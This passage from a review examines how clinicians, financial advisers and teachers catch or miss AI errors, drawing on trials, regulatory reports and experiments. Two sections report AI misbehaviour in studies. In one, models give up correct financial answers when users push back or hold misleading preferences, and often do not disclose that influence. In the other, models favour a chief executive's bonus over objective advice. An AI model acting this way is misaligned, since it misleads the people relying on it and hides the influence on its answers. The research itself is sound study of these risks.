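The trial also gives unusually direct evidence that clinicians relied too little on the AI. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the AI's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them, neutral in 4.0%, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, followed it partly in 57.3% and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel considered only 28.4% of these decisions justified.

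Most of the advice that clinicians ignored must have been sound. Even if the 232 ignored alerts included all 82 that the panel rated neutral or unsafe, the other 150 were safe. Ignored alerts account for less than a third of the 716 unjustified decisions. In most of the rest, clinicians probably followed good advice only in part, for example by adding a test but keeping an unsuitable drug.

The clinicians were not necessarily wrong in every such case, because the panel worked from the records and a clinician may have known something that was not in them. One clinician in the earlier study complained that the AI gave red alerts for injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. But clinicians probably did not have good unwritten reasons in most of the 716 cases.

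Doctors often accepted wrong advice in the experiments with planted errors, while clinicians at Penda resisted correct advice. The timing of the advice may partly explain the difference. A clinician at Penda has already made a decision, and has perhaps explained it to the patient, before the alert appears. When Penda tested the tool, it found that clinicians were uncomfortable going back on what they had told a patient, so it moved the alerts earlier. Berger and colleagues similarly found that people who disagreed with an AI mostly kept their own answer.

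Ignoring a correct alert can be very serious. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died during the first month of the study by Korom and colleagues. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and a recheck of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because the alerts did not always display properly at that stage.

### Harmful advice and errors in the record

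An earlier version of AI Consult gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians used that version between July and September 2024. The physicians found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%). Clinicians fully adopted this advice in 25 of these visits, partly adopted it in 42 and did not act on it in 48.

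Clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice, compared with 22% of the beneficial advice by the researchers' count. The comparison is not quite fair, because a clinician can "adopt" some harmful advice by doing nothing, whereas beneficial advice often requires a change of plan. When the researchers re-examined the cases that reviewers had called major safety concerns, they found that most involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already chosen. The AI's failure in such cases is closer to the steering described in the previous section, since it approved the clinician's own mistake.

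The tool still removed more risk than it added. It helped clinicians reduce or remove a risk in their own plans in 118 visits, while its harmful advice reached the final record in 67. Reviewers had found safety concerns in 37% of the clinicians' original notes, so the clinicians' work needed much more correction than the AI's.

Still, harmful AI advice ended up in 4.6% of the final records, where the next clinician could rely on it. The AI also made plain factual errors in 3.4% of its responses. For example, it interpreted "FGC", a clinician's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. A clinician who had just examined the patient would spot that mistake at once, but a colleague reading it later in the finished note might not.

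When AI writes the whole note, the clinician has to check every sentence. In their report of the trial, Agweyu and colleagues cite a Japanese pilot trial in which notes drafted by AI and checked by a clinician were better than notes written by clinicians alone, and no less accurate. That result is encouraging about the quality of the average note, but a pilot trial is a poor way to find occasional dangerous errors.

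### Breast screening in Sweden

Radiologists in Sweden did better with AI in a much larger trial that divided the work differently. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI support. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reported that screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it.

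According to the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. False alarms did not rise significantly. Doctors diagnose *interval cancers* between screenings, and many are cancers that the previous screening missed. These were 12% less common with AI, though this difference could be due to chance.

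As *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains, the AI in this trial sorted scans by risk, sending those with low or intermediate risk to one radiologist and those with high risk to two, and also helped the radiologists interpret them. This saved effort on the lower-risk scans and kept a second human check for those most likely to show cancer. At Penda, by contrast, the clinician who had made a decision also judged whether the AI's criticism of it was right.

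Sorting scans by AI score also carries a risk, because only one radiologist reads a scan that the AI wrongly scores as low-risk. If such errors had been common, interval cancers should have increased, but they did not. The trial compared two complete systems, so it does not show how often radiologists corrected the AI or which part of the system produced the gain.

In another screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, Dembrower and colleagues had two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. A scan that the AI scored above a set level went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Dembrower and colleagues found this better than the conventional method. Berger and colleagues propose a similar separation of judgements.

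### Drafted replies in everyday use

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) examines how far AI replies to patients differ from what doctors would write. It is the full report of the Dartmouth research mentioned earlier, which used 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians from 2020 to 2024. The researchers trained models on 144,000 of these and used the rest for tests of up to 300 messages each. They compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written themselves, but did not observe doctors editing or sending the drafts. The finding that editing may take longer than writing is therefore an inference from how much the texts differed.

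The AI drafts differed greatly from the clinicians' replies. In one test, drafts from three models without special training covered on average 26% of the content of the clinician's reply, and only 7% of the drafts' content matched anything in it. Not every mismatch is an error, since two good doctors would also write different replies. The models were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones, which the researchers tested only on a set of partly invented messages.

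The models were particularly poor at asking patients for more information. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A doctor who reads such a draft quickly may find nothing false in it and not notice that it leaves out an important question.

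Studies of doctors who had AI drafts in their own inboxes give a better idea of how doctors use them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes several studies in which clinicians used between 12% and 20% of the drafts. In one, use rose to 36% after nurses joined the study. In another, doctors with access to drafts spent more time reading messages, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer replies. These studies mostly measured use, time and clinicians' opinions. They do not show how many errors reached patients, so they cannot confirm the high miss rate in Biro's simulation.

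### Whether clinicians lose skill

A clinician who relies on AI for long enough may become worse at working without it, and so worse at noticing its mistakes. This would raise h, the clinician's own error rate in the earlier error formula.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied whether doctors at four centres in Poland became worse at finding growths in the bowel on their own after the centres introduced AI to help. In colonoscopies performed without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

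The fall is large, but the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. A change in workload or patient mix over the same months could explain some or all of the fall. The study also covered only a few months, so the effect might fade as doctors get used to switching between working with and without AI, or it might grow.

Korom and colleagues found signs of the opposite at Penda. The share of visits in which a clinician's first entry triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group during the study, and hardly changed in the other group. The clinicians seem to have learned from the alerts to avoid some mistakes. But AI Consult rated those first entries, so the clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that didn't trigger red alerts. Nobody tested how they performed without the tool afterwards.

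Software that points out growths during a colonoscopy does some of the searching for the doctor, while AI Consult criticises a decision the clinician has already made. AI Consult's approach may preserve skill better, but no study here compares the two.

### Why trials miss rare harms

The Kenyan trial found no serious event that its reviewers blamed on the AI, but it was too small to rule out rare serious harm. If the tool seriously harmed one patient in 5,000, there would still be about a 39% chance of seeing no such case among the 4,693 patients in the AI group. At Penda, which has about 400,000 visits a year, the same rate would mean about 80 seriously harmed patients annually.

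If such a case did occur, the reviewers would still have to recognise it. Only 31 patients in the main analysis went to hospital or died, 14 with AI and 17 without, so one or two extra cases would not stand out. Agweyu and colleagues report a calculation that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such events. Some harms would also appear too late to be counted, since a missed cancer, for instance, would seldom cause a treatment failure within 14 days.

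The earlier safety review has the same weakness, although it started from advice that physicians had already identified as harmful. Follow-up found no injuries among the 67 patients whose records contained such advice, but in a group this small, the true rate of injury could be as high as about 4%. *From model failure to system harm* uses the two Kenyan studies to argue that researchers should count harmful advice, its adoption by clinicians and injuries to patients separately. Harmful advice is common enough to measure in a sample of 1,500 visits, but clinics may find injuries only if they keep looking for them after a trial has ended. Agweyu and colleagues recommend that health systems monitor these tools continuously, much as they already do with new drugs.

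## Financial advice: regulators' reviews, surveys and tests of models

There is much less evidence about harm from professionals' use of AI in financial advice than in medicine. No published experiment seems to have given working advisers faulty AI advice, as Qazi's trial did with doctors, and none seems to have tracked whether AI-assisted advice left clients worse off. According to *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), researchers have mostly compared AI with professional advisers, studied services that combine the two, or studied AI on its own. The remaining evidence is indirect and comes mainly from regulators' reports on how firms use AI and tests of models with no adviser present.

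An experiment with advisers would be harder to design than one with doctors, because many financial questions have several defensible answers. In Advisor Perspectives, Dan Zimon, who builds documentation tools for advisers, describes a client with health problems, a low tolerance for risk and an unclear income. One sensible adviser would leave her savings in money market funds for now, and another would buy her an annuity today. Researchers could still plant factual errors, such as a wrong fee or tax rule.

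### Where an error could enter one recommendation

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulator of US brokers, has asked its members how they use generative AI. The most common use is summarising documents and extracting information from them, according to *GenAI*, a chapter of FINRA's 2026 oversight report. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that the previous year's report listed three uses and the new one adds a dozen, including drafting documents and tailoring recommendations to customers.

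Zimon looked at the official brochures of 28 advisory firms that mention AI. Eleven described using it in recommendations, ratings or portfolios, 13 in operations, client service or research, and four discussed only risks or possible future use. He did not choose the firms at random, so these figures can't show how common each use is.

Several of these uses can contribute to a single recommendation. Suppose a 45-year-old client changes jobs and asks whether to move $300,000 from her old employer's pension plan into an account that her adviser manages.

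| Step | Possible AI error | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Notes of the meeting | Omits that she may need the money for a house | The adviser's memory, or a recording |
| Summary of the old plan | Misreads the yearly fee | The plan's own documents |
| Research | Gives an outdated tax rule | The current rule |
| Choice of investments | Relies too heavily on one answer about risk | Her past behaviour and wider finances |
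| Letter to the client | States an uncertain benefit as a fact | A comparison with the evidence in the file |

An early error is hard to catch because each later step may be consistent with it. Suppose the AI misreads the fee on a client's old plan as 1.2% a year when it is 0.2%, and the new account charges 0.8%. Moving her $300,000 then appears to save her $1,200 in the first year, but it actually costs her an extra $1,800. If her investments grow by 5% a year before fees, after 20 years she will have about $83,000 less than if she had stayed in the old plan. She may never find out, because her savings will still have more than doubled.

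Asking the AI to criticise its own recommendation would probably not help if it still relied on the wrong fee. Zimon makes the more general point that an AI's original assumptions and omissions can remain after it criticises its own work.

A client's answer about risk can make the advice unreliable even if the AI reads it correctly, because people do not answer consistently. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) gave seven language models 800 real household profiles and changed only the answer about risk. The models based the share of stocks largely on that answer. In a US survey that questioned the same households twice, two years apart, 41% changed their answer.

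A standard statistical remedy is to pull an unreliable answer towards the average. Suppose the average answer on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5, and 40% of the variation in answers reflects lasting differences between people. A client's answer of 8 then counts as 6.2 (5 + 0.4 × 3). If she answers 6 next time, her adjusted score falls by 0.8 points instead of 2. *Same Person, Different Advice* estimates that such a correction would reduce the swings in the models' advice by a factor of 2.4 to 3.3. An adviser who knows how a client behaved in the last market crash can make a similar adjustment by judgement, but both methods give the client something other than what she asked for.

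### What the law expects of advisers

US investment advisers are fiduciaries. Their duty of care requires them to give advice that suits the client and has a reasonable basis. Their duty of loyalty forbids them from putting their own interests first and requires them to disclose conflicts of interest. Brokers are subject to a separate standard, Regulation Best Interest, which requires them to put retail customers' interests ahead of their own when they make a recommendation (Almazora, 2026, *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*).

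Examiners from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US markets regulator, check whether brokers weigh costs and reasonably available alternatives. In the pension example, one alternative is to leave the money where it is. A broker who relied on the misread fee would have compared the two options wrongly, and the software's mistake would not in itself excuse him. The law firm Debevoise advises firms that they remain responsible for recommendations influenced by generative AI.

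FINRA applies its existing rules to AI as to any other tool. Rule 3110 requires each brokerage to have a "reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to its business". In its 2026 report, FINRA suggests that firms test their AI tools, keep logs of prompts and outputs, record which version of a model they used, and have people regularly check the output for errors and bias. These suggestions are not new requirements. FINRA also warns that a model may misinterpret a rule or use inaccurate client data, but it gives no figures on how often this happens or how often brokers notice.

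Firms need records of how advisers use AI so they can trace and investigate errors. Zimon says many advisers already use ChatGPT to test a pension recommendation before a meeting, without keeping any record of it. He argues that advisory firms must decide whether they have to keep these prompts and answers as records. For a pension transfer, he proposes a single page with the adviser's question, the AI's suggestion, the risks the adviser identified, any advice the adviser overrode and why, and a dated signature. Zimon sells tools for keeping such records, but the page would still let a supervisor see whether the adviser had corrected anything.

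### FINRA's proposal on approving communications

Brokers currently need a supervisor's approval before they send many kinds of promotional material. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14*, published on 9 July 2026, proposes to relax this rule, partly because of the speed and volume of AI-generated communications. Each firm would set out in writing which communications need approval in advance, based on risk factors such as how complex the product is and whether the message recommends an investment. Firms that don't approve everything in advance would have to train staff, monitor what they send and keep evidence of both.

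The change would affect mass communications more than personal advice. The approval rule covers written messages to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days. An AI-drafted email to one client about her pension counts as correspondence, which firms already choose how to supervise. FINRA would keep its ban on false and misleading statements, and firms would remain responsible for everything they send. They could use AI to help supervise communications if they vetted, tested and monitored it.

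The notice also contains a rare figure on how well human approval works in finance, though it doesn't involve AI. From 2023 to 2025, firms filed 1,315 communications that contained their own performance rankings or comparisons of funds. FINRA found that 176 of them (13%) broke its rules, even though a qualified supervisor must approve each communication before it is filed. Some of the faults may have been technical, and nobody knows how many others the supervisors caught. FINRA considers the rate relatively low and proposes to let firms file such material after they use it.

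Gupta, in *Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, argues that firms should instead show that they control the system that writes the messages. He writes that when a model drafts 10,000 of them, "reviewing any one of them is theater". This objection doesn't apply to reviewing a proper sample. If a firm checks 300 messages at random and finds no errors, it can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Up to 100 of the 10,000 messages could still be faulty, so sampling helps the firm assess the system but doesn't protect each client.

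### Inspections and enforcement

The SEC's examination priorities for fiscal 2026 included whether algorithms produce recommendations that fit investors' profiles and whether firms have controls to confirm this, LexBlog reports. Examiners would also check firms' policies for supervising AI, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. Many firms may not be ready for these checks. Shaw (2026), in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks*, says that few have clear policies on human oversight. This fits the survey cited earlier, in which most registered investment advisers had no written policy on AI.

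A written policy can also be misleading. In Financial Planning's *Monitoring employee AI use?* (2026), Zimon, the head of an AI risk company, predicts that examiners will ask to see a firm's AI policy and then ask how the firm carried it out. Zimon thinks a firm that bans AI but doesn't enforce the ban may be worse off than one that allows AI, because its advisers will tell examiners they use it anyway.

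The SEC's (2026) exam priorities for fiscal 2027, published in October, still include advisers' fiduciary duties, conflicts of interest and recommendations. But *Six Takeaways from the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities* (Hunter, 2026) cites a law firm's view that the emphasis on AI has moved from what firms say about their own tools to how they defend themselves against AI-enabled threats, such as a faked voice message from a chief executive. The SEC document calls AI "super intelligence", a term that a recent executive order requires federal agencies to use.

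Regulators do not appear to have publicly penalised an adviser for passing on a language model's mistake. Debevoise describes US cases of "AI washing", in which financial firms made misleading statements about their use of AI. According to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*, the SEC's enforcement chief says the agency's lawyers are looking for at least two kinds of AI-related fraud: schemes that use AI to deceive people on social media, and companies' failures to disclose their use of AI properly. Neither kind covers an adviser who trusts a faulty AI summary.

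This absence is weak evidence that such errors are rare. A client who loses money through bad advice may blame the market, and an adviser who used a private chatbot account may leave no record of it. The SEC also brought fewer cases of every kind. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) counts 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, continuing a decline.

British regulators have chosen to rely on existing law. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) commissioned the Mills Review of AI in retail finance, published in July 2026. According to Brinsa's *Advice Without an Adviser* (2026), the review proposes no AI-specific rules and relies instead on existing measures. These include the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives accountable for what their firms do. The FCA's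 head of consumer investments has confirmed that the regulator will not press for new legislation (*FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, Professional Adviser, 2026).

Much of the FCA's concern is about people who ask a chatbot directly, without an adviser. Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026) reports an FCA board member's warning that the boundary between regulated and unregulated AI advice is becoming blurred. The FCA also plans to test how firms use AI, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). Those tests could provide better evidence on advisers if they cover advisory firms.

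### How models respond to a user's views

Sycophancy is a risk for advisers as well as doctors. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) used financial questions to test models for sycophancy. The researchers all work for Writer, which sells AI to businesses, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

The researchers used two sets of questions. FinanceBench questions require facts and calculations from company filings that the model is given, while Finance Agent questions require the model to find the documents itself. After the model answered, a simulated user sometimes told it to try again or proposed a specific wrong answer. In other runs, the researchers gave the model information about the user's preferences or past opinions that conflicted with the correct answer.

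On FinanceBench, the eight models averaged 84% without interference, 77% when told to try again and 71% when the user proposed a wrong answer. The effect of wrong proposals varied widely between models. GPT-5.2 stayed at 87%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 87% to 45%. On Finance Agent, wrong proposals lowered the average from 52% to 37%.

User preferences did much more damage on FinanceBench:

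| Model | Correct with no user information | Correct after a wrong proposal | Correct with misleading preferences | Wrong answers that did not acknowledge the preferences' influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 87% | 49% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 69% | 55% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 71% | 24% | 52% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 79% | 76% | 27% | 73% |

Harmless information about the user, such as a liking for short answers, left accuracy at 80% to 85%. The drops in the table therefore come from the content of the preferences, not from the extra text. Using another model to filter out the misleading preferences restored only part of the lost accuracy, bringing GPT-5.2 to 67% and Gemini 3 Pro to 61%.

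These results come from a stress test, so everyday accuracy should be higher. The researchers had a model write user preferences designed to lead to a wrong answer. One invented user was a senior analyst who had reported AI assistants for calculating too high a growth rate and could block the firm's use of AI tools. Another user's team had its own simplified formula for how long Amazon takes to pay its suppliers. A model that follows that formula is arguably doing what the user wants, and its main fault is not disclosing that it used the formula.

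Still, the risk to advisers is plausible. If an assistant has stored an adviser's view that employers' pension plans are expensive, it may be less likely to flag the misread 1.2% fee. An adviser can see when he has contradicted the AI, but he may have forgotten what it stores about him. When GPT-5.2 received the stored preferences through a simulated memory tool, its accuracy fell only to 79%, but 90% of its wrong answers did not disclose that the preferences had influenced them.

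Pressure from users affects models' advice much less when an investment is an obvious fraud. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, Powdthavee (2026) ran 3,360 conversations in which simulated investors asked seven models about 12 investments, some of them fraudulent. The models never endorsed a fraudulent investment in their first reply, even when the investor was enthusiastic. When 1,201 members of the public played the adviser, they endorsed the frauds 13% to 14% of the time.

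The human participants were not professional advisers, so the comparison does not show that AI is better than professionals. The models were also very cautious, endorsing legitimate low-risk investments, such as an index fund, 44% of the time, compared with 78% for the human participants. GPT-4o mini weakened its fraud warnings sharply after the investor pushed back. A promise of impossible returns is much easier to recognise than a calculation that uses the wrong formula, which may be why these models held firm so much more often than those tested by Zhao and colleagues.

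### How models respond to a user's incentives

An AI may favour the person it works for even if that person expresses no opinion. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) asked eight models from different companies whether a fictional firm should cut spending that would lower its profit now but might pay off later. A document said that the chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. The forecast was just above that target in half of the trials and $30,000 below it in the other half. The researchers told each model that it reported to the chief executive, the board or an external auditor, and instructed all of them to be objective.

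The experiment had 5,757 successful trials. When the bonus was at stake, models that reported to the chief executive recommended larger cuts, on average by 8.1% of the budget, or about $6,000 on a $75,000 research programme. The increase was 3.5% of the budget for models that reported to the board and 4.3% for those that reported to the auditor. The bonus or the missed target therefore seems to have influenced even the models that reported to the auditor.

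The difference between the chief executive's AI and the auditor's is 3.8 points, with a p-value of 0.065. This misses the usual threshold of 0.05, even though So and Imas used a more lenient one-sided test. Two other results support the finding. The bonus made no detectable difference when the decision was about buying equipment, which did not affect operating income. In a follow-up, recommended cuts rose by 12.2 points when the bonus went to the AI's supervisor and by 4.2 points when it went to another executive.

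Five of the eight models made significantly larger cuts for the chief executive when his bonus was at stake, but o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku did not. After pilot tests, So and Imas had chosen some models that were likely to respond more and some that were likely to respond less. Newer models may behave differently.

So and Imas studied a company's spending decisions, with no client involved, so it is only an inference that an AI would do the same for an adviser paid by commission. Suppose the adviser in the pension example earns a fee only if the client moves her money, and his AI assistant can see this in the firm's records. The assistant might give more weight to the benefits of moving, and the adviser would then have what looks like independent support for the choice that pays him. So and Imas also had no human comparison group, so their results can't show whether AI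 would make an adviser's existing bias worse.

If the effect does carry over, the wording of the instructions will matter. So and Imas told some models that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence the recommendation. Among the four models they could compare, this reduced the effect of the bonus from 9.7 points to 1.9. A general instruction to identify conflicts had a smaller and less certain effect. An advisory firm could give its model the same specific instruction about the adviser's commission, but it would still have to disclose the conflict to the client.

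### AI advice compared with human advice

AI errors matter less if the adviser would have made worse ones without AI. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 US adults to write requests for advice on saving and investing. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 versions of these requests and simulated the outcomes for people who followed its advice for life. They judged the results against a standard economic model of how people should save and spend over a lifetime.

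The model's broad advice was good. Nearly everyone who followed it would own shares, mostly through diversified funds, and have more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. Its detailed advice was worse. It relied on round numbers and fixed rules, recommended spending too little in retirement, and did not bring portfolios back to their intended mix after markets moved. It also told people who lost a job to cut spending sharply, even when they had enough savings to avoid this.

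A professional could correct some of these faults by asking better questions. When the researchers used a structured prompt with full financial details and a reference to lifetime planning, spending became smoother and the advice relied less on simple rules, but the AI still did not rebalance portfolios. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) found that personalised AI advice improved investors' decisions only when the AI had accurate information about their preferences. Participants could not tell the better AI adviser from the worse one, so a client is unlikely to notice if her human adviser gives the AI the wrong details.

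Human advisers are an imperfect standard too. Choukhmane and colleagues cite earlier research showing that their advice can be expensive and poor, and is affected by conflicts of interest and misconduct. Almazora describes a June 2026 SEC alert about advisers who failed to disclose conflicts or described them misleadingly. AI could help an honest adviser avoid mistakes, but a dishonest one can ignore an accurate model's advice or keep asking until its answer supports a sale.

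An adviser who asks a model the same question five times might be able to choose the answer he prefers, because AI advice varies. Choukhmane and colleagues cite a comparison by Rumpf and others of ordinary people, professional advisers and language models. The models' recommendations depended far more on the client's attitude to risk than those of either human group, and also varied considerably by chance. An adviser who asks only once will not see that variation.

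AI can also share biases that human advisers have. In simulations by Choukhmane and colleagues, men were advised to hold more shares than women were. About two thirds of the gap came from differences in what men and women wrote. The rest came from the stated sex, which the researchers tested by adding "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to the same request. Studies of human advisers have found that men and women receive different advice, partly because advisers treat them differently. An adviser who pastes a client's details into a chatbot could check for this bias by changing the stated sex and asking again.

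## Teaching: content analyses, grading studies and false accusations

In one experiment, working teachers saw a wrong mark labelled as AI's and could correct it. Financial advice has no comparable experiment. Teachers also pass on AI errors when they teach from AI-written material, and when they accuse a pupil of cheating because software has wrongly labelled an essay as AI-written.

### Lesson plans and worksheets

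In August 2024, Trust and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot to write an ordinary lesson plan and a "highly interactive" one for each of the 53 standards in the Massachusetts eighth-grade civics curriculum. They received 310 plans containing 2,230 activities. Gemini declined some topics, including elections. The models are long out of date, so the results are best treated as historical.

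The researchers sorted the activities by the thinking they required, using Bloom's taxonomy, a six-level scale that runs from remembering facts to creating something new. They coded each activity by its most demanding task, but 45% still required pupils only to remember facts, and 10% reached the top three levels. The researchers found no specific content about civil rights or the experience of marginalised groups in 94% of the activities. One ChatGPT plan on civil rights for race, gender and disability did not mention the Americans with Disabilities Act.

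These are weaknesses of emphasis. Trust and colleagues did not count factual errors, and they had no teacher-written plans for comparison. Studies they cite found that the materials teachers sell one another online are often of low to moderate quality too. The AI plans used the word "analyze" for many activities that only required pupils to explain or apply what the teacher had just told them, so a teacher who skims such a plan will think the lesson more demanding than it is.

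Counts of factual errors are scarce. The clearest comes from a British trial in which human tutors supervised LearnLM, a Google model for teaching, as it drafted messages to pupils. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports that the tutors flagged factual errors in five of 3,617 drafts (0.1%). One draft quoted a pupil as saying that the highest common factor of 6 and 9 was 2, and the tutor changed the 2 to a 3. The true number of errors may be higher, because errors found in only one of about 720 messages are easy to miss. A lesson plan also has more room for error than a short message about mathematics. *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (2025) cites earlier research by Powell and Courchesne that found factual errors and invented resources in AI-generated lesson plans.

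AI material can also be accurate but unsuited to the course. One teacher interviewed for *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) generated a 12-question test and found that only three or four questions matched the textbook. He kept using AI to write tests but checked them against the book. Another teacher in the study warned that AI can give incorrect content a polished structure, and that a colleague without a grounding in the subject would pass the errors on.

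In interviews for *Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025), ten educators had personally noticed falsehoods in AI output, and many said that, to limit the risk, they used AI only for material they could review before pupils saw it. But interviews cannot identify errors that the teachers missed. *Shiksha Copilot* (2025) describes a lesson-planning tool for schools in India where separate curators concentrated on accuracy, while teachers adapted the plans to their own classes. That division of labour makes sense if teachers are better at adapting material for their pupils than at correcting its content, as the earlier research on ready-made materials suggests.

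Nobody seems to have published an experiment that put factual errors into AI-written teaching materials and counted how many teachers caught them, as Biro and colleagues did with drafts for doctors. Errors in class are also harder to find afterwards than errors in a clinic. Clinicians at Penda left notes that physicians could rate, but few schools record what a teacher told a class. A wrong date in a worksheet also never leads to anything as visible as a hospital admission. The harm to each pupil is usually slight, and nobody in the class is likely to suspect the worksheet.

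### How AI marks compare with human marks

AI still marks university essays unreliably. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) describes a test of three leading systems, including the versions of Claude and ChatGPT current in April 2026, on more than 750 undergraduate essays. The systems gave the same degree class as human markers only about half the time, and they often misjudged the best and worst essays. The researchers warn that AI marking rewards style over substance and "underestimates brilliance". Human markers also disagree with one another, so some of the mismatches may not be AI errors.

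AI can show a small but steady bias when marking exams. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on handwritten university exams, using detailed marking guides. The agent awarded 0.68 marks more than the human marker on average, and its marks were similar in a second session a week later. That difference will not change most students' grades, but it will lift a few over a grade boundary. The researchers conclude that AI can assist an instructor but should not replace one for students near a boundary.

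The problem at Cambridge is harder to fix than a steady bias, which a university could subtract from the marks if it knew about it. If AI gives an excellent essay and a decent one the same mark, no adjustment to the marks will separate them.

Bias against particular groups in AI grading depends partly on the training data. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, compared human and AI scores on science questions for pupils still learning English. They found no AI bias when the training data included about 1,000 or 30,000 of these pupils, but possible bias when it included only about 200. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) reports larger-than-expected differences between groups and calls for corrections. Both studies used models trained specifically to score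 answers, so the results may not apply when a teacher pastes an essay into a chatbot.

### Whether teachers correct a wrong AI mark

For *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos asked 1,339 Greek teachers to mark a pupil's exercise that already had a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The suggestion was always wrong, because each teacher saw an exercise with either four of its five answers right, which deserved 8, or only one right, which deserved 2. Teachers also had a list showing which answers were right. The researchers chose at random whether to tell them that the 5 came from a colleague or from an AI grading system.

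The table shows how far the teachers' own marks were from the fair mark, on average.

| Suggested mark | Labelled as a colleague's | Labelled as AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

After statistical adjustment, the AI label increased the remaining error by 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or about 22%, when the mark was too harsh. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no clear difference, but the interval (−0.63 to 0.41) doesn't rule out a fairly large one.

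The label mattered much less than the teachers' general failure to correct the suggested mark. The suggested 5 was three points out, and teachers' final marks were still wrong by 1.4 to 1.9 points on average, even though they could work out the right mark from the list with simple arithmetic. The suggestion may not explain all of that error, because no group marked the work without one. Some teachers may have given credit for effort or weighted the five answers differently.

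It is unclear why teachers deferred more to a harsh AI than to a harsh colleague. Goulas and colleagues' main explanation is that teachers saw the AI as competent, but teachers rated its ability below the colleague's in both situations. The effect appeared larger among teachers under 51 and those confident with technology, though the differences between groups were uncertain. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, labelling advice as AI-generated made no significant difference to how doctors handled wrong advice.

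If the finding extends to essays, AI's tendency to underrate the best work would do more harm. If AI gave an excellent essay a middling mark, the pupil would need the teacher to raise it, and teachers were less willing to make that kind of correction when they believed the mark came from AI. In ordinary marking, the teacher would also have no list of right answers and might have a hundred other essays to mark.

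### How a detector's error becomes an accusation

AI detectors estimate from the wording of a text whether a language model wrote it. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that plagiarism software can show a teacher the copied source, but an AI detector gives only a verdict and a score. When a teacher acts on the score, the pupil faces an accusation, which carries more weight than a software estimate and is harder to dispute.

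Suppose 1,000 pupils each submit an essay, and 100 of the essays are AI-written. A detector flags 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 18 (2%) of the other 900. Pupils therefore wrote one in six of the 108 flagged essays themselves. A teacher who knows that the detector flags only 2% of honest essays may conclude that a flagged pupil is 98% likely to have cheated, when the true figure is 83%.

The share of flagged essays that pupils wrote themselves depends on how many pupils cheat and how often the detector is wrong. In each row below, the detector catches 90% of AI-written essays.

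| AI-written essays per 1,000 | Honest essays wrongly flagged | Total flagged | Innocent essays among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 108 | 18 (17%) |
| 20 | 2% | 38 | 20 (52%) |
| 100 | 0.7% | 96 | 6 (7%) |
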